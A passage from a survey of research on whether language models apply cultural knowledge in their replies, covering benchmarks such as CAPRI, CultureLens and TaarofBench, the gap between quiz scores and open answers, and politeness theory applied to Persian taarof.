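| Interpretation | English | Yes | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Interpretation | Korean | No | 0.23 | 0.70* |
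| Interpretation | Korean | Yes | 0.28 | 0.72* |

Only five of the 16 correlations are significant, and Kim and Lee found no consistent pattern when they looked at individual superstitions. They conclude that multiple-choice questions are limited as a test of cultural reasoning. Their results support quizzes more than that conclusion suggests. All 16 correlations are positive, and with 12 models a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so a moderate relationship would often fall short. But the 16 results come from the same 12 models, so they are not independent. The models also range from small open ones to Claude 3 Opus, and the more capable ones may do better at everything, including tasks unrelated to Korea.

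Most of the models correctly identified the traditional Korean belief that an apple eaten at night is poison, but all 12 failed the traps based on it, one of which involved serving apples to Korean relatives in the evening. Claude 3 Opus called apples a great choice for a mother-in-law's dessert. Yet when asked in an interpretation question to explain a reaction to apples, it mentioned a Korean belief that eating them at night upsets the stomach. It had some of the relevant knowledge but used it only when the question suggested that something had gone wrong.

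Kim and Lee later tested five newer models, and all of them got at least 29 of the 31 quiz questions right in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 31, but earned only 78 of a possible 184 points on the English traps that mentioned no culture. A model has little reason to bring up a Korean superstition when an English speaker mentions a roommate who likes seaweed soup, so that score is less bad than it sounds. When told that the people were Korean, Gemini scored 155. Claude 4 Opus got only one fewer quiz question right than Gemini, but scored 116 on these traps, 39 points lower.

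### Choosing an answer and giving one

Some of the apparent gap between knowledge and behaviour may arise because the quiz overstates what a model knows. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 59 questions in two formats. The questions cover the culture of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria, including how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. In one format, the model picks from four options. In the other, it explains the answer in two to four sentences without seeing any options, and a native-speaking linguist grades the explanation.

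GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right option 97.2% of the time and gave fully correct explanations 26.0% of the time. None of the other models gave fully correct explanations more than 4.5% of the time. These figures combine questions in English and Igbo, but the linguist rated only about 4% of the answers to English prompts as correct, so language isn't the main problem.

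The results depend on a single grader, and the wrong options may have been easy to rule out. But strict grading can't easily account for a drop of more than 70 points. The drop also affects how the other studies should be read, because a model that correctly rejects the green hat may be unable to explain what the hat means. If so, "recognised but broken" includes taboos that the model could barely explain.

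In one case, the effect of training on multiple-choice questions did carry over to open answers. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, studied models that change their answers with the language of the question. Told that the user is British, a model might name Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. The researchers gave three open models multiple-choice questions in eight languages from BLEnD, the quiz on everyday habits, and trained each model to prefer the answer it gave in the most languages. They then removed the options and asked for a short phrase.

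The open answers became more consistent in 29 of 30 comparisons, and the increase was significant in 12. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma 2 27B's consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.66 with answer options and from 0.24 to 0.28 without them. Training on a quiz can therefore make a model's open answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent while its accuracy on BLEnD fell by 7.8 points for countries in the training data.

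In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) distinguish between knowledge of a culture and the skill of using it in communication. They asked six models to write children's stories and explain school topics for people of 193 nationalities, but did not give the models a quiz. The texts differed more between nationalities than between repeated attempts for the same one. For example, a story for an American child had Tommy finding a red apple, and one for an Indian child had Raj playing near a mango tree.

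Bhatt and Diaz then checked whether countries with similar values, according to two international surveys, also got similar texts. The relationship was weak, slightly positive with one survey and mostly slightly negative with the other. They conclude that tests of what a model knows do not correlate with tests of what it writes. Their data don't quite support this, because they compared the texts with people's survey answers, not with the models' own scores on a test of values or knowledge. There is also no obvious reason why two countries with similar views on family or religion should get similar stories about farm animals.

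### Multiple choice in language teaching

Almost all of this evidence is about norms and content, such as whether a model mentions the superstition or recommends the hat. It shows very little about how directly, politely or insistently the model speaks. Bhatt and Diaz acknowledge that they looked only at vocabulary, not tone or formality. A model could get full marks on the seaweed soup question even if the user found its warning rude.

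Language teachers have more experience testing how people say things. They call the ability to use language appropriately in context pragmatic competence, and Brown (2001), in *Pragmatics tests*, counts at least six types of test for it. One is the multiple-choice discourse completion task, in which students are given a situation and choose the best thing to say. In another, students write or say their own response. Researchers can give the same students both tasks to see whether those who choose good responses also produce them.

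In 2006, Japan's national university entrance examination introduced an English listening test with multiple-choice items of this kind, and about half a million people took it each year. Setoguchi gives an example in which a woman asks a man about his weekend and he says that he has started a really good book. The right continuation is "Really? What's it about?" One wrong option is an offer to lend the book, which would make sense coming from the man later in the conversation.

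In most earlier tests of this type, the wrong options were different ways of making a request, an apology or a refusal, so students had to judge which was most appropriate. In the Japanese exam, the wrong options contradict a fact or come at the wrong point in the conversation. This was reasonable for an exam meant to test listening. It also gave each item a clear answer by removing most of the judgement about manner, much as CulturalBench did when it dropped questions on which people from the same country disagreed.

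Multiple choice can work for some kinds of wording. *Developing an empirically-driven aural multiple-choice DCT for conventional expressions in L2 pragmatics* describes a test of set phrases for language learners, with options drawn from things learners had said. First, 134 students in China took the multiple-choice test and also responded aloud to the situations. Another 251 students and 89 native speakers then took a revised version. The researchers compared the learners' choices with what learners said aloud, and judged the test a practical alternative to recording and transcribing everyone.

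This is the best precedent for treating the choice of a phrase as a stand-in for producing one, but it covers a narrow skill. A set phrase has only one or a few conventional forms, which a student either knows or doesn't, whereas how hard to press a guest to eat is a matter of degree. The result is also about people, and we can't assume that choosing and producing are as closely linked in a language model, especially after the Igbo results.

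Some researchers also observe what learners do outside tests. *A Tale of four measures of pragmatic knowledge* compares written tasks, oral tasks and role-play with the requests that 27 Iranian learners of English made in class over 15 weeks. The traps and open questions in the studies of language models described above are closer to conversation than a quiz is, but they are still tests, and nobody has checked them against what models say to real users.

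### The case for keeping quizzes

A model can't warn a user about the green hat if it has never learned what the hat means, though it may still avoid the mistake by refusing or by suggesting a scarf. PolyLM's results fit this argument, but they come from only one model. The comparison of recognised and unrecognised taboos doesn't support it, but that comparison counts a refusal as a success even if the model didn't recognise the taboo.

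Knowledge is also worth testing for its own sake. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four leading models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday behaviours, and compared the estimates with survey ratings. The models greatly underestimated the differences between societies. For many of the behaviours, their estimates only weakly matched which societies were more accepting, although they did better on kissing and flirting. A model that underestimates these differences may not adapt to them, even if it can write well.

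Quizzes also take much less work to mark. Uzor and colleagues scored 78,144 multiple-choice answers by comparing letters with a key, but their linguist could grade only 1,415 open answers, which covered a fifth of the questions. Anyone can check a key, but grading an open reply depends on the judgement of a person or a model, whose reliability also needs testing.

The positive correlations in Nunchi-Bench make quizzes somewhat useful for ruling out weak models, at least until every candidate gets nearly all the questions right. After that, a quiz is more useful for diagnosis. When a model recommends the green hat, a developer can ask it directly what that gift means in China. If the answer is wrong, the developer needs to supply the fact, but if it is right, more facts about hats are unlikely to help.

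## Why known conventions do not reach the reply

A model might be able to explain what a green hat means in China and still recommend one because it does not use that fact when writing the reply. To adapt a reply to a user's culture, a model has to infer the user's background from the conversation, recall the relevant convention, and apply it without a reminder.

Suppose a user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retail chain, and later asks how hot an oven should be for drying herbs. A model that completes all three steps works out that the user is probably French, recalls that people in France use Celsius, and gives the temperature in Celsius. A quiz question on the same convention would be "Which temperature scale do people use in France?" This question tests only recall, because it names the country and asks for the convention directly. CulturALL often gives clues to the country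 instead of naming it, so it also tests inference, but it still scores a short factual answer.

### A name and a phone number

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) test inference and application separately. Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 short conversations in English between a user and a chatbot, each about a picture. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US.

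Most of the conversations end with a question about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. The model has to reply with a number and a unit, but only the unit affects the score. Miao and colleagues chose units because each country has a standard, so every question has a definite right answer. For the same temperature, "104 °F" is right for an American user and "40 °C" is right for a French one.

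In one conversation, the user wants help with a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The chatbot asks for a name and phone number to find the user's account. The American user gives the name James and the number (302) 555-0182, while the French user gives the name Antoine and the number 06 12 34 56 78. The user then asks what temperature the thermometer shows. The rest of the conversation is the same for both, so a model that adapts its answer has to rely on the name and the number.

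Each conversation comes in six versions:

| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| No conversation | The picture and the final question |
| Neutral | The whole conversation, with phrases such as "an online platform" in place of the cues |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, then the question |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, then the question |
| Full, with cues | The whole conversation with both cues |
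| Full, country stated | The neutral conversation plus "I am from" and the country |

For each version, Miao and colleagues asked models either to name the user's country or to answer the user's question. Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they gave the right unit about 30% to 60% of the time. One cue raised country accuracy to about 80%, while unit accuracy rose far more slowly. With two cues, the models identified nearly every country but still often gave the wrong unit. When the user stated the country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama 3.2 11B.

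These results come from 3,672 conversations per version, so sampling error does not explain them. People could also interpret the cues. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country gave a suitable unit 91% of the time, although Miao and colleagues had removed annotators who misunderstood the task or got most answers wrong.

The prompt for the unit task even included an instruction to fit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background". CAPRI therefore does not quite test whether models adapt unprompted, and they might do worse in ordinary use.

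A program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and US dollars would score 74% on CAPRI, weighted by the number of conversations. A model could therefore do fairly well without inferring anything, and the models scored lower than this when they had no cues. Metric units are right for nine of the ten countries on temperature, eight of the ten on speed, and eight of nine on distance and room size, where Miao and colleagues left out the UK because it mixes metric and imperial units. Prices are the most demanding part of the test because the ten countries all have different currencies, so dollars are right for only one.

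### What a model that joined the steps should score

Miao and colleagues describe the ideal answer with a formula:

P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

Here X is the conversation, B is a possible background and y is an answer. P(B | X) is how likely each background is, given the conversation, and P(y | X, B) is how likely the answer would be if the user had that background. The formula multiplies the two for each background and adds the results, which gives a weighted average of the answer's probability across the user's possible backgrounds.

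For example, suppose that a cue leaves a model 80% sure that the user is French, with a 10% chance each of Brazil and the US. Suppose also that the model gives the right temperature scale for a known country 95% of the time. This is how likely it should be to answer in Celsius:

| Background | Probability of the background | Probability of Celsius | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
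| Brazil | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| US | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.860 |

If the question were about a price, only the French row would contribute to an answer in euros, and the total would be 76%.

Across the whole test, a model that identifies 80% of the countries and knows 95% of the conventions should get about 76% of the units right through correct inference alone (0.80 × 0.95). It should get some more right by luck, because a model that mistakes a French user for a Brazilian will still answer in Celsius. Its accuracy on units should therefore be close to its accuracy on countries, or higher. The models' accuracy on units was much lower, which suggests that they often answered without using the cue.

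### Writing down the middle step

Miao and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering, and the models chose the right units more often, even without further guidance. When the researchers also told the models to infer the user's background first, the best model in each family that could reason this way chose the right unit at least as often as it had named the right country.

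The added instruction did not mention Celsius, euros or any other convention, so the models must have supplied these from knowledge they already had but did not use when they answered directly.

The guided prompt helped larger models more. The gap became small for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL 32B and Gemma 4 31B, but remained clear for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. Larger models also linked the user's background to the choice of unit more often in their written reasoning. Miao and colleagues used a program to find explicit links, marked by a word such as "so" or "therefore". It found them in 97% of the reasoning by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71% of that by the 8-billion one. For Gemma, the share rose from 3% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. The models probably made the link more often than these figures suggest, since nine of ten sampled cases without an explicit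 link contained an implicit one.

Research on questions that require two facts offers a possible explanation. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that could recall a person's year of birth almost perfectly. When they first had to identify an intermediate person without writing anything down, most scored near random guessing. Only the largest Transformers (the standard design for language models), with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came before the question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly, but their later processing layers often did not use it.

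CAPRI's questions have the same structure, with the user's country as the intermediate fact. Once a model has written "the user is French", it needs to recall only one more fact. This explanation fits the results, but Miao and colleagues did not look inside the models to test it.

### Heart-eyed women

In translation, too, a model can choose the right answer in a quiz and then not use it. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested models on sentences from novels that contain culture-specific expressions. One Chinese sentence says that women are stubborn, using the word *xinyan*, which is written with the characters for "heart" and "eye". In a multiple-choice question, a model correctly picked "stubbornness" as the translation. It then translated the sentence as "Women are all heart-eyed".

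Yuan and colleagues tried a two-stage method. The model first listed the cultural expressions in a sentence, explained them and suggested translations. It then translated the sentence with these notes available. The table shows how accurately the models conveyed the expressions' meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Known" means the model had correctly answered all the quiz questions about a sentence.

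| Model | Known, direct | Known, two stages | Not known, direct | Not known, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.01 | 4.01 | 3.23 | 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.74 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.77 | 5.01 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.89 | 5.21 | 4.36 | 4.49 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Results from the three Qwen models support this, since these models improved more on the expressions they had knowledge of. However, the gains were small, and Llama did not improve. A model scored the translations, and its rankings agreed only moderately with those of human translators, who also agreed only moderately with each other. The notes helped much less than guided reasoning did in CAPRI, perhaps because a translator who knows what an expression means still has to fit that meaning into a good sentence, whereas a unit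 needs no further work.

### What models assume by default

When a model does not use a cue, its answer depends on its defaults, which vary with the question. Given no cues, most of the models tested in CAPRI declined to guess the user's country or guessed the US, and Qwen3-VL 32B guessed the US 94% of the time. Yet Miao and colleagues found that the models preferred metric units, which Americans do not generally use. The models nearly always gave prices in dollars. This may be because "USD" appeared about twice as often in a large collection of web text as the terms for all the other tested currencies combined.

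Asking in another language solves only part of the problem. When Miao and colleagues translated the 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, Qwen3-VL 32B easily identified the users' countries. But it still answered in dollars 29% of the time when given only the question, and 5% of the time when given the full conversation with both cues.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, studied such defaults in 32 models. They asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as the national emergency number, without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50% of the replies included the American answer, compared with 26% expected from the overlap between countries' answers.

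Most often, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, so this does not mean that half the replies were wrong. For example, a model answered a question in Korean about the international dialling code by listing the codes for South Korea, the US and Japan. The American answer replaced the local one in 6.5% of replies. One model, asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution.

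Training models to follow instructions increased their American default, mainly because it taught them to list more answers. Larger models also had a stronger American default, although larger models did better in CAPRI. The two results are consistent because CAPRI's guided prompt included an instruction to work out the user's background, and these questions did not.

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) compared the same kind of default with the answers models give when told the country. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across several languages, models usually did at least 10 percentage points better when a question in English stated the user's country than when the language was the only clue. The gap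 was smaller in larger models, at 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B.

In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, a single word from the culture, such as the name of a local dish, closed much of the gap. A single cue had far less effect on the choice of units in CAPRI. The difference may come from the format, because Veselovsky and colleagues had models choose between a local and an American answer, whereas models in CAPRI had to come up with the unit themselves.

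Veselovsky and colleagues also altered the internal state of one model, Gemma 2 9B. They calculated how that state differed, on average, between prompts with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and added the difference while the model answered other questions. When the model had to choose a likely city, this raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80%, although the prompt did not name a country. The model evidently had the local knowledge already, and adding the difference made it more likely to use that knowledge.

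### When the prompt contradicts what a model knows

Models can also fail to use their knowledge because something in the prompt overrides it. CultureLens, the benchmark in *The Culture Within*, has 9,261 scenarios based on norms from 75 countries. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a project plan with several errors, and the model must advise someone on how to give feedback. The documented norm is to avoid direct criticism, but one version of the prompt states that people in Thailand generally criticise each other directly.

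When the prompt gave only the country, between 58% and 75% of the models' open-ended answers followed the documented norm. Adding a false norm to the prompt reduced this to 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, 16% for Gemma 3 12B and 43% for Qwen 3.5 27B. Even with two answers to choose from, all three models did worse than random guessing.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. A mechanism called attention lets a language model draw on earlier words as it processes each position in a text. The researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from attending to the words of the false norm while they answered. In cases where a model had given good advice when told only the country, this raised the share of good answers from 26% to 89% for Llama and from 18% to 86% for Gemma. It helped much less in cases where the models had not known the norm to begin with. The models therefore still had their knowledge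 of the real norm when they saw the false one, but the false norm kept them from using it.

The models took in true and false norms at the same layers, and did little to check either against what they knew about the country. The way the prompt presented a norm mattered more. This table shows how often the models still gave advice that fitted the documented norm, for four ways of presenting the false one:

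| Model | Credited to a guide to local customs | No source given | Described as hearsay | User adds a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 18.0% | 30.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.5% | 15.2% | 45.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.0% | 48.0% | 86.0% | 91.0% |

A chatbot that looks up information online could be especially vulnerable, since a travel site's mistake would reach the model with a source attached.

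Training Llama on good answers for named countries improved its advice when the prompt gave only the country, but its resistance to false norms fell from 17% to 6%. Adding examples of correcting a false norm raised resistance to 85%, though Llama then followed true norms somewhat less often.

Resistance isn't always desirable. A Thai user who says that people in their office criticise each other openly probably knows the office better than a national guide does. If a model accepted this and advised the user accordingly, CultureLens would count the advice as a failure, because it scores against the documented national norm. The same problem would arise with the Japanese user whose colleague hates ceremony.

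### Why units are not a test of style

CAPRI can isolate cases where a model fails to apply what it knows, because a unit is either right or wrong for a country. There is no comparable right answer for how modestly a person from France should describe an achievement, or how often a host in Iran should repeat an offer. A model could choose the right unit for every user in CAPRI and still address all of them in the same brisk tone.

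A cue to a user's culture also gives a model less reason to change its style than to change a currency or unit. A French phone number is good evidence that a price in euros will be useful, but poor evidence of how its owner likes to receive criticism. A user can convert a unit the model guessed wrong, but may find it patronising if the model becomes elaborately deferential because of their name.

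The remaining 1,320 conversations in CAPRI ask models to describe a time of day with a word such as "afternoon" or "evening", or a quantity with a word such as "few" or "some". These choices have no fixed answer, so Miao and colleagues could measure only whether answers changed with the user's background. In one set of clock pictures, the first cue made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switch from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The model responded in nearly the same way whichever country the cue indicated, so a changed answer does not necessarily show that the model adapted to the user's culture.

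CultureLens comes closer to measuring style, since some of its norms concern directness. However, it tests what the model advises someone else to do. A model could advise a user in Thailand to give gentle, indirect feedback and then bluntly criticise that user's own draft.

### Ability or default behaviour

Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it can answer) and its propensities (what it assumes when a question leaves something unspecified). If a prompt closes a gap without adding facts, the gap seems to come from the model's default behaviour.

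This is mostly right for the larger models in CAPRI, although the ordinary prompt had already asked them to take the user's background into account, and they still fell short. They succeeded when the prompt spelled out the steps and they had room to write them down. These models can adapt units when they reason in writing, but may not be able to do so reliably when they answer immediately. The smaller models still showed a clear gap even with guidance, so they seem to lack part of the ability. The strongest models of 2026 may do better, since CAPRI's only closed model was a small, fast one and its largest open model had 32 billion parameters.

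The distinction matters more to developers than to users. A developer can change a default with a standing instruction or further training, whereas fixing a lack of ability may require a larger model. A user who asks a question without explaining their background gets the unsuitable reply either way.

Some evidence suggests that models have a wider range of style than they use by default. Yuan and colleagues found that translations made without special instructions tended to be close to literal ones. When they told GPT-4o to aim for a natural effect on the reader, its naturalness score rose from 4.61 to 4.94 out of 7, while its score for fidelity to the source fell from 5.10 to 4.94. But that instruction specified which way the style should change. A model told to infer the user's background still has to work out how direct or modest to be, and written reasoning may not help much with that.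 In the translation tests, written reasoning improved naturalness less than any other quality.

Using CAPRI's guided prompt to adapt style could also make replies more stereotyped. When Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, stating the country in the prompt made the stories more alike and more stereotypical. Similarly, a user called Antoine might get the right currency, but in a reply shaped by the model's stereotype of how to talk to French people.

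## Why a reply can be polite and still culturally wrong

A reply's manner is harder to score than its units of measurement, partly because the same words can signal different things in different places. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, imagine someone asking an employee whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who is running late might answer "No", while a Japanese employee might answer "It is possible". That answer signals hesitation in Japan but sounds like a yes when translated literally into English.

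Judgements of which replies are appropriate can also differ between neighbouring countries. *PragAlign* (2026), a study of software that helps people write replies, compared Chinese and Japanese judgements and found that they agreed in only five of ten matched cases.

### Two kinds of face

Many researchers who study politeness in language models start from the work of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who argued that the same principles underlie polite speech everywhere. They made this argument in *Universals in language usage* (1978), an essay based on three unrelated languages, and in the book *Politeness* (1987).

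In Brown and Levinson's politeness theory, everyone has a public self-image, called face, with two sides. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act freely without others imposing. Asking, offering, criticising and even thanking can threaten either side, so speakers soften what they say. Positive politeness builds rapport, as in "I love what you did with the opening." Negative politeness keeps a distance, as in "I wonder if you might have a moment."

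How much softening an act needs depends on its weight, W:

W = P + D + R

P is the listener's power over the speaker, D is the social distance between them, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. All three are low when someone borrows a pen from a close friend and high when they ask a new boss for a week off. The theory therefore allows for cultural differences, since the same request can weigh more in one country than in another.

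In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, Matsumoto (1988) argued that Japanese differs more deeply than this, because its speakers care less about their own territory than about their position in a group and whether the group accepts them. For example, the sentence "Today is Saturday" asks for nothing and criticises nobody, but the speaker still has to end it in *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu* to fit their relationship with the listener. Another example is *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, a phrase people use on first meeting, which is polite even though it imposes on the listener by literally asking for favourable treatment.

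Defenders of the theory replied that a powerful listener makes any act more threatening, which would explain the choice of ending. Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, objects that this does not explain why naming the day of the week should threaten anyone at all. Haugh bases Japanese politeness on "place", meaning the group people belong to and where they stand relative to others. For example, students often drop the polite suffix *-san* from a close friend's name, which marks them as members of the same group. When they talk to that friend's parents, they have to use the suffix, because in that conversation the friend belongs to the parents' family.

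Pizziconi takes the other side in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*. Japanese speakers also soften blunt statements, for instance by changing "You are too excited" to something like "Aren't you too excited?" Pizziconi thinks that languages share such devices, and that cultures differ in what counts as gaining or losing face. Even this milder view makes it hard to score politeness automatically, because a program that counts "please" and "perhaps" relies on an assumption about what threatens face, and both sides expect that to vary across cultures.

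### "Be my guest this time"

A polite reply can be culturally wrong under taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. People repeat offers after a refusal, decline gifts that the giver then presses on them, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes an Iranian taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. A foreign passenger might reply "That's very kind, thank you so much!" An Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as a ritual and insist on paying, perhaps by saying "No, I couldn't possibly."

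The foreigner's reply is warm and grateful, and it would pass a check against any list of polite phrases. The mistake is to take the driver's offer of a free ride literally. Brown and Levinson's theory can describe this mistake as an imposition on the driver, but only if the person applying it already knows that the driver expects to be paid.

Taarof is also hard to reconcile with the idea that style can change while content stays the same. "Thank you" and "No, let me pay" are opposite answers, but the expected outcome is the same because both people expect the passenger to pay. Similarly, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first and then accept, so the employee still drinks the coffee, as they would have by accepting at once. A single reply in such a ritual may not be enough to separate style from content.

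### How TaarofBench works

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, such as gifts, compliments and paying the bill. They identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references, wrote 100 scenarios from them and had OpenAI's GPT-4 produce variations. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the results. Each scenario has six parts:

| Part | A scenario that calls for taarof | A scenario where taarof is out of place |
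|---|---|---|
| Setting | An office in Iran | A meeting in Iran |
| User's role | Boss | Employee |
| Model's role | Employee | Chief executive |
| Context | The boss gets up to pour some coffee | The employee has brought everyone a traditional drink |
| User's words | "Do you want some coffee?" | "Would you like to try some?" |
| Expected reply | Decline at first | Accept, since declining could seem disrespectful |

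The model receives everything except the expected reply and answers in its own words. GPT-4 then gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the answer meets the expectation. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4's judgements agreed with human judgements 94% of the time.

Unlike a quiz question, a scenario requires the model to notice that a custom applies. In about 44% of the scenarios the model has to start the ritual, in 26% it has to recognise and answer a ritual phrase, and in 31% it has to keep the exchange going, for instance by insisting on paying.

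Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, who grew up with Persian in the family but outside Iran.

| | Calls for taarof | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
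| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models' high scores in the second column are weak evidence that they know when taarof is out of place. Anyone who takes every offer at face value will do well in that column and badly in the first, and both the models and the non-Iranians show this pattern. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, so a model that always performed the ritual would score about 70% overall, higher than the 56.2% scored by the best model, DeepSeek V3.

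The models did best on gifts, perhaps because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also include an initial refusal. Making requests and answering compliments were the hardest topics.

### Polite by one measure, wrong by another

Sadr and colleagues then ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source program from Intel that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. At least 42.8% of the replies therefore failed the benchmark even though the program rated them polite or somewhat polite.

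In one of these replies, a co-worker offers the model some of their lunch, and the model says it would love to try some, without first declining. In another, a fellow student praises the model's handwriting, and the model says it has been practising a lot. In a third, a host asks about a sandwich, and the model thanks them and says the bread is too plain.

Polite Guard rates the wording, while the GPT-4 judge checks whether the model did what the situation required. *T-FIX* (2025) found a similar limit when experts checked a language model's analysis of politeness. The experts agreed with it about "thank you" and "please", but less often about indirect or culturally specific politeness. For example, the model treated "we" as a sign of solidarity when the word referred to an institution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from taarof that a good score on a Western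 politeness rubric does not show that a model behaves appropriately.

One approach is to base the rubric on the culture's own ideas. *ADAB* (2026), an Arabic politeness dataset, uses labels that combine Western theory with concepts from classical Arabic rhetoric, such as "gentle speech".

Checking whether a reply mentions the right norm would not solve the problem. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write out the norms relevant to a request and gave them to a second model that wrote the reply. With Qwen3.5-4B as the second model, the share of replies containing a relevant norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8% on one benchmark. Mentioning a norm is useful when someone wants advice. But a passenger who told the taxi driver that Iranians customarily refuse such offers would be stating the norm instead of following it.

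A reply can pass TaarofBench's yes-or-no marking and still be offensive. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate "especially given our genders". In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, GPT-4o met expectations 43.6% of the time with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. Some of the correct answers to women relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that men should pay.

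### Asking in Persian

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised every model's score. On the scenarios that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, a slightly smaller gain than GPT-4o's 33.1 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2 points, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Mentioning Iran in an English prompt mattered less. When Sadr and colleagues removed the country from the prompt, the three larger models' scores barely changed, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5.

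Veselovsky and colleagues found the reverse for facts, where stating the country in English usually helped models more than using the country's language alone. Manner may be more closely tied to language because people perform taarof with set Persian phrases, and models learn many of these phrases when they learn to continue Persian conversations. If so, an Iranian who writes to a chatbot in English will mostly get English manners, even after mentioning Iran.

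Other tests also suggest that language changes a model's manner. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), testers found that English refusals began with phrases such as "I cannot do", while Persian ones often began with an explanation or offered an alternative without stating a refusal. The model judge missed Persian refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, so a more indirect style can also distort the scoring. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared how several ways of prompting for interpersonal advice affected features such as tentativeness and emotional expression, using 600 questions and 12 languages. The effects varied substantially from model to model.

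### Teaching the ritual

Adding 12 worked examples to the prompt, one per topic, raised Llama 3's score on test scenarios that call for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%. Sadr and colleagues also trained the model in two ways, using good replies for supervised fine-tuning and pairs of better and worse replies for direct preference optimisation. They tested it on 105 scenarios that were not in the training data.

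| | Calls for taarof | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The second column is reassuring, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would have got worse there. However, judging by the percentages, only 27 test scenarios were of this kind, so the rise from 63.0% to 70.4% is just two more correct answers.

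The trained model had learned some stock polite phrases. Before training, when a friend offered to buy popcorn at a cinema, the model suggested splitting the cost. After training, it insisted on paying and added "You're a guest in our home", which makes no sense at a cinema. Sadr and colleagues list this reply as a success, and it does meet the benchmark's standard.

### Later Persian tests

All five models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. Later evidence on taarof is limited and comes from small models. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) tested seven models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. The models averaged 76.7% on factual questions and 55.4% on multiple-choice questions about social situations. The two sets contain different questions,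 so part of the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty.

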